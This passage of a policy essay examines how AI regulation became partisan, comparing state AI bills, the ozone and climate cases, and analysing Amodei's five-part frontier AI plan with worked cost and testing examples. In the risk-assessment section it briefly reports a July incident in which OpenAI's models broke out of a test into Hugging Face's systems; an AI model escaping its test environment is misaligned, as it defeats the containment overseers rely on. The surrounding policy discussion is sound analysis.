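These changes fit the leaders-first account better than sorting, because enough people are unlikely to have changed party within two years to produce them. Still, Democrats may have decided for themselves whose side technology companies were on after watching the companies' heads attend Trump's inauguration. The questions behind these changes also concern trust in companies. When Annenberg asked twice in 2026 whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, the partisan gap stayed about the same. Party loyalty therefore seems to have affected whom people trust on AI sooner than what they want done about it.

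### How AI bills became partisan in the states

Lawmakers usually have to take a position before most voters have heard of a bill. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how lawmakers did this with AI laws in American states between 2019 and 2022, surveying 129 state legislators and following the debates over laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identified four things that can set off a party dispute: how a bill's supporters describe the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area it seems to belong to.

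An Idaho bill shows how much the description of a problem matters. In 2019 a Republican legislator proposed a law on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first said that such software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that there was a problem. The supporters then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. They dropped a requirement that the software be free from bias, kept one that made its documents public, and won unanimous support. The bail industry helped draft the bill because the software threatened its business.

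In Illinois, disagreement over AI in hiring depended on the proposed remedy. A 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, a small group of Republicans opposed a proposal that some employers report applicants' race to the state. Similarly, legislators from both parties in the survey agreed that it was better to start regulating AI early, but 67 percent of Democrats and only 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal regulation to looser oversight.

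Colorado's two laws suggest that who testifies also affects whether a vote splits by party. In 2021, insurers opposed a bill on unfair discrimination by insurance algorithms, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics testified for limits on facial recognition in schools and policing, customers of the companies selling it were divided, and some Republicans voted in favour. But the two bills covered different subjects, so the academics' testimony may not be the reason for the Republican votes.

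Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, and just 2 percent of the legislators they contacted answered the survey. Even so, their cases show that the people writing a bill can attach it to whichever area of policy has the most favorable politics, a process that neither voters nor national leaders control. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping". An AI bill about transparency may get votes that a bill about racial equality would not, even if both apply to the same software.

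Agreement gained this way may not last. Jacobson and colleagues think that some Republicans voted for weak rules to avoid stronger ones, while some Democrats voted for them as a first step toward stronger rules.

### The ozone layer and climate change

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, President Reagan's administration signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of CFCs, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. In 1995 Tom DeLay, a leading House Republican, tried to repeal the American phase-out, but his party did not take up the cause.

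Climate change began as a similar kind of issue. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to act on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that just under half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. Eight Republicans voted for a bill to limit greenhouse gases that passed the House in 2009, but no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which included climate spending.

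| | Ozone layer | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the remedy | A few companies had to replace one family of chemicals | Most of the economy had to change its energy supply |
| Industry | DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits | Many oil and coal companies fought limits |
| Evidence | Scientists could measure a hole, and ultraviolet light causes skin cancer | Harm builds up gradually, and much of it lies in the future |
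| Best-known political leaders | Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, both conservatives, backed the treaty | Al Gore, a Democratic vice president, became the best-known campaigner |

Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but a third helps. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, a treaty change to reduce them, by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. Climate change deeply divided the parties at the time, but American manufacturers already had substitutes to sell and wanted the amendment. A narrow remedy with industry support could therefore attract Republicans even on a partisan subject.

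AI has features of both issues. Only a few companies build frontier models, as only a few made CFCs, and some of them have asked for rules. But they disagree about which rules, and they have no harmless substitute to sell. The worst dangers are also predictions, so scientists can't observe them as they observed the ozone hole over Antarctica. A rule about one dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, resembles the limits on CFCs more than a general slowdown does, because it doesn't affect most of the industry's business.

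### Whether advocates should try to stay out of party politics

Effective altruists have debated whether to try to keep AI safety from becoming partisan. Those who want to try fear that one party will make opposition to safety rules part of its identity. They often mention gun control, which was mainly a matter of crime prevention until activists took over the National Rifle Association in 1977 and made it a question of rights. The two parties still agree on some gun laws, such as those that keep guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. Partisanship would therefore do less damage to AI safety if only a few rules are necessary.

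Their proposals include:

- staying on neutral terms with AI ethics, so that the public sees the two fields neither as one movement nor as rivals;
- a confidential database where laboratories report incidents, modelled on the one American aviation uses;
- standard tests of dangerous abilities, so that politicians of both parties argue from the same facts;
- forums where experts and ordinary citizens discuss AI before the parties take fixed positions;
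- briefings for both parties, and early access to reports for journalists of different political leanings.

The state cases give some support to keeping a distance from AI ethics, because bills about racial bias divided legislators more than bills about transparency did. But Idaho's law passed unanimously only after its sponsor dropped the requirement that software be free from bias, a large loss for anyone who mainly wanted to stop biased software. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment, not about AI policy, in which people became less polarised after a conversation where someone from their own party disagreed with them or someone from the other party agreed. Republican critics of Trump's AI policy may therefore do more than neutral experts can to keep party loyalty from deciding opinions on AI.

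The opposing view is that fear of partisanship is not a good reason to hold back from pushing for a policy, because many major laws have come from one party. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of people, passed without any Republican votes and survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. An idea that offends nobody is also easy to ignore, while a party that adopts a cause brings it staff, money and votes. Even a party out of power can help through officials, states and charities, as the environmental movement has found. Supporters of this view may still prefer neutrality if they give up nothing by it. The case for joining the left includes a related argument, that AI is too large an issue to keep out of party politics.

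Partisan laws are not always so durable. In 2025 Republicans cut back many of the clean-energy tax credits that Democrats had passed three years earlier, and Trump had already revoked Biden's order on AI. Such reversals matter more for laws meant to prevent catastrophes than for most other laws. A tax credit that is in force half the time still delivers about half of its benefits, but a testing law that is in force half the time may achieve nothing if the dangerous model appears during a gap.

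The best strategy also depends on where and when advocates want to act. Until January 2029, a federal law that Trump opposes would need many Republican votes, so making AI safety a Democratic cause would be a poor way to pass one. In California and New York, Democrats can pass laws on their own and already have. But voters elsewhere notice which party passes them. If Macy and colleagues are right that early positions are hard to reverse, a series of laws from Democratic states could give Republicans in Congress a reason to oppose the same rules, unless Republican states such as Utah pass some too.

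## Which AI policy questions can be decided separately

Joshi's argument against party packages is strongest when the positions in a package are independent. Some of the eight AI policies are nearly independent, but others rest on the same belief about AI or do little unless governments also adopt another policy. Politicians also sometimes trade one policy for another. The table lists the main factual question behind each policy, the values in conflict, and whatever else most affects the answer.

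| Policy | Main factual question | Main values at stake | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Do tests predict which models will cause serious harm? | Public safety and quick access to new tools | Open-weight rules, since filters do not protect downloaded models |
| A pause on advanced AI | Could people lose control soon, and would rivals stop too? | Avoiding irreversible harm and gaining AI's benefits sooner | Testing, to show when to stop and restart; chip controls |
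| Limits on open weights | How much does an open model add to what attackers can already do? | Safety and the freedom to own and study AI | Chip controls and foreign developers' releases |
| Chip export controls | Do they slow Chinese laboratories more than they help Chinese chipmakers? | National security and free trade | Little else |
| Federal preemption | Would federal rules be as strong as the state laws they replace? | A single national market and local self-government | The federal rules that come with it |
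| Liability for harm | Can courts trace the harm, and can the company pay? | Compensation for victims and the cost of innovation | Testing, which produces evidence; preemption |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Do the chatbots harm children, and do age checks work? | Protection of children and privacy | Preemption, because states have passed such rules |
| Data-centre construction | Who pays for the extra electricity and grid equipment? | Economic growth and local consent | Little else, unless the aim is to slow AI |

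Facts will not settle every dispute in the table. Someone who thinks no company should befriend a child, for example, will oppose companion chatbots whatever studies find.

### Answers that rest on one belief

Someone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years has reason to favour testing, a pause and limits on open weights together. But the downsides of the three policies differ greatly, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about which policies to support. Suppose a catastrophe counts as 1,000 units of harm, and each policy has the downsides and effect shown here.

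| Policy | Cost in units | Share of the danger removed | Worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1 | One tenth | 1 percent |
| Limits on open weights | 5 | One tenth | 5 percent |
| A pause | 100 | One half | 20 percent |

On these invented figures, a person who puts the chance at 10 percent should support testing and limits on open weights but oppose a pause. People can also disagree about how much danger each policy removes. Scott Alexander, for example, fears an AI takeover but thinks open weights add little to that danger now.

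Someone can support testing AI models without believing that humans could lose control of them. An official who thinks that idea is science fiction may still want to know whether a model can help criminals shut down a hospital.

Child-safety rules hardly depend on beliefs about how dangerous AI is. A legislator deciding whether a chatbot may pose as a twelve-year-old's girlfriend needs evidence about children, not a forecast of superintelligence. Data-centre siting is similar for a county worried about electricity bills. If the county refuses a data centre, AI will not slow down much, since the developer can build somewhere else. A national moratorium intended to slow AI down is different, because the case for it depends on how dangerous AI is.

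### Normal technology or superintelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained why people's expectations about AI tend to produce whole sets of policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because somebody has to turn a new method into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. This leaves time to deal with problems as they appear. People who expect superintelligence soon see much less time, so they favour keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation.

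The policy each side favors could worsen the problem the other side fears. If AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone relying on a few models that might fail. If superintelligence is near, spreading powerful models widely means nobody can withdraw them. A compromise between the two policies could bring some of both problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for policies that would help, or at least do little harm, whichever view is right. They recommend research on AI's risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against attack. An email filter, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

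People who expect faster change support some of this too. Anthropic (2026) divided its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, into two parts, one on developers' duties and one on public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. In a late 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect faster change in supporting transparency, auditing and more government capacity to follow what AI companies are doing.

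Alexander and Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, had earlier replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting language models quickly, even in cautious professions such as medicine. The group also rejected the idea that society can wait for better evidence before dealing with speculative risks.

Their case is strongest for AI research, because an AI laboratory can use its own model the day it finishes training, while a hospital may take years to adopt a new system. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is good evidence that the usual delays in adoption do not protect against rapid change inside a laboratory, but it does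 not show that the rest of the economy will change as fast. Amodei also says models cannot yet build their successors without people.

Policies that suit both views are a sensible place to start, but they may not be enough if the view that expects faster AI progress is right. Incident reports, for example, help prevent a catastrophe only if a serious warning comes first.

### Policies that need each other to work

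A limit on American open-weight models does little if people can download an equally capable foreign one. If an American company would have published a model in January and a Chinese company publishes its equal in April, the limit delays attackers by three months. It may also push American businesses towards Chinese models in the meantime. Chip export controls that held the Chinese company back until December would lengthen the delay to eleven months. Somebody who supports limits on open weights therefore has a reason to care about chip exports, but somebody can favour chip controls for military reasons without having a view on open weights.

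Testing and liability affect each other through the courts. A victim's lawyer could use test results to show that a company knew its model was dangerous. But if the law treats a passed test as a complete defence, testing weakens liability. A legislator who wants both has to say in the bill whether a company that followed the testing rules can still be sued.

Data centres and chip exports are also connected, but only for people who want to limit total computing power. If America stops building data centres but keeps selling chips abroad, much of the construction may move to other countries. A town that objects to the noise of data centres would still get what it wants.

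### Preemption as a bargain

Some politicians who oppose preemption by itself will accept it in return for federal rules. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, published a discussion draft of a national law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would override some state laws and replace them with federal duties. Developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and people could sue over defective AI products. The draft also includes protections for children online and for artists whose voices or faces are copied with AI.

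In exchange, the draft would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, along with most state laws on digital copies of people. A parent who cares mainly about chatbots might readily accept this trade, but someone who cares mainly about biological weapons would first need to compare the draft's federal rules on catastrophic risk with the California and New York laws they would replace.

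AI companies have made similar offers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules.

Whether such a bargain is worth taking depends on what the states would otherwise do. Suppose existing state laws are worth 4 points of safety, and there is a 40 percent chance that California will soon pass a much stricter law that raises the total to 10. The whole country would benefit from that law because companies usually sell the same model nationwide. Leaving matters to the states is then worth 6.4 points on average (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4), slightly more than a federal law worth 6 that blocks all state rules. If the chance of the stricter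 California law is only 20 percent, leaving matters to the states is worth 5.2 points on average, and the federal law is better.

A federal law that set a minimum and let states go further would be worth more than either. If the stricter California law had a 40 percent chance of passing, the federal minimum would average 7.6 points. But lawmakers who want a single national rule would have little reason to vote for it, so safety advocates may not be able to get it passed.

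Anthropic's positions on federal preemption of state AI laws depended on the terms, so a vote for or against preemption in general could not express any of them. In June, according to Quartz (2026), the company wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it said preemption should be "surgical" and leave subjects such as child safety to the states. In the autumn, it showed lawmakers a confidential draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

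### The five parts of Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) outlines a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Instead he proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier".

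People can mean very different things by "pacing". Twelve days before Amodei's essay appeared, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what the word meant, so opponents attacked ideas that supporters did not hold and supporters promised benefits that might never come. Amodei's essay is specific enough for readers to accept some parts and reject others.

**Risk assessments.** *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to make companies assess the dangers each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Existing laws concentrate on models that the public can use. The case for going further depends on whether a model can do serious harm before its release, and the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems suggests that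 it can. Sceptics would have a stronger case against the requirement if outside investigators kept finding dangers that the companies' assessments had missed, because the assessments would then give false reassurance.

**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for threats to national security, including help with biological and cyber attacks and loss of control. Michael Parekh (2026) adds in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the government could block a model's release or stop its training, and that Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

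A test can be accurate enough to justify a warning but not a ban. If one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, it will flag an average of 2.8 models out of every 20, of which 1.9 are safe. These mistakes do little harm if a flag only means that experts take a closer look, but if a flag stops a release, about two-thirds of the blocked models would have been harmless. Evidence of many false alarms would therefore be a reason to accept testing but reject the power to block releases, unless the one dangerous model would do enormous harm.

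David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. He said the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If each test cost $5 million, a large lab with two models would pay $10 million, while a company that adapts 40 small models for its customers would pay $200 million.

Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which largely answers Sacks's objection for now. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. Extending the rules to those models would make that objection much stronger. Data on which models criminals actually use would help show whether exempting smaller models is safe.

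**Outside evaluators inside the laboratories** would have the same sort of access as employees and would check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors in September, and David Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that supervisors influence banks only because the government can punish banks severely. Writing the evaluators into law would meet part of this objection if the law included penalties.

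Someone who distrusts government power could accept evaluators and still oppose any power to block models, because evaluators can inform the public without stopping a model. The best evidence of their usefulness would be whether they find problems that a company had not disclosed, and whether the company lets them publish.

A **speed limit** would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which The Straits Times attributes partly to competition and investors. Parekh notes that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

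The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of work at the old speed, and researchers keep working at that speed during the wait.

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old speed | 164 days | 165 days | 169 days | 172 days |
| Twice the old speed | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
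| Ten times the old speed | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

The wait slows research very little if AI barely helps with it, and a lot if AI speeds it up tenfold, which is the situation Amodei fears. So a person who doubts that AI will soon improve itself could accept the rule as a precaution with little downside, even if they reject the rest of the plan. They might still object that companies could evade it by disguising research as product work.

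The strongest argument against the 90-day wait is that foreign rivals would ignore it. If development runs at twice the old speed, the wait adds 45 days to each new model, so a six-month lead over an equally fast rival that does not wait would disappear after about four models. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, and he wants tighter export controls to protect it. Evidence that those controls do not slow Chinese laboratories would weaken the case for a long wait, but not the case for risk assessments.

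**Pacing the frontier.** Regulators would set capability levels that a model could not pass unless its safety and security had improved to match. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability levels, run by a qualified agency, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the result "something close to a license to train", because the agency could block a model's training even if no disaster was imminent.

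This goes much further than what Anthropic proposed in October. Amodei had written in June that the government should block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But the company's confidential draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that labs could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

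Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill and that the company said it would revise it. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act and might even make dangerous models harder to stop. An "imminent" risk is difficult to prove for a model that is still being trained. It is too early to judge the November plan, because a bill may not keep the plan's broader power.

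The case for letting an agency stop a large model's training depends on whether experts can predict the model's abilities. If small models and early results predict them well, the agency could reasonably stop the training. If new abilities often come as a surprise, the agency would be guessing, and it would do better to test finished models while keeping them secure.

People can also accept the capability levels without the agency. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei. It called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which laboratories could raise only after proving their safeguards. Parekh observes that the proposal specifies no government role and no means of enforcement. People who see an abusive government as the main danger may prefer that version, while those more worried about a laboratory cheating will want a law.

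The five parts also depend on one another to different degrees. Capability levels are useless without reliable tests, so it makes little sense to support pacing the frontier and oppose testing. Evaluators inside the laboratories could start work without either policy. A waiting period needs only a rule for deciding when a new model is much more capable than the last one, and Congress could pass it in a separate bill.
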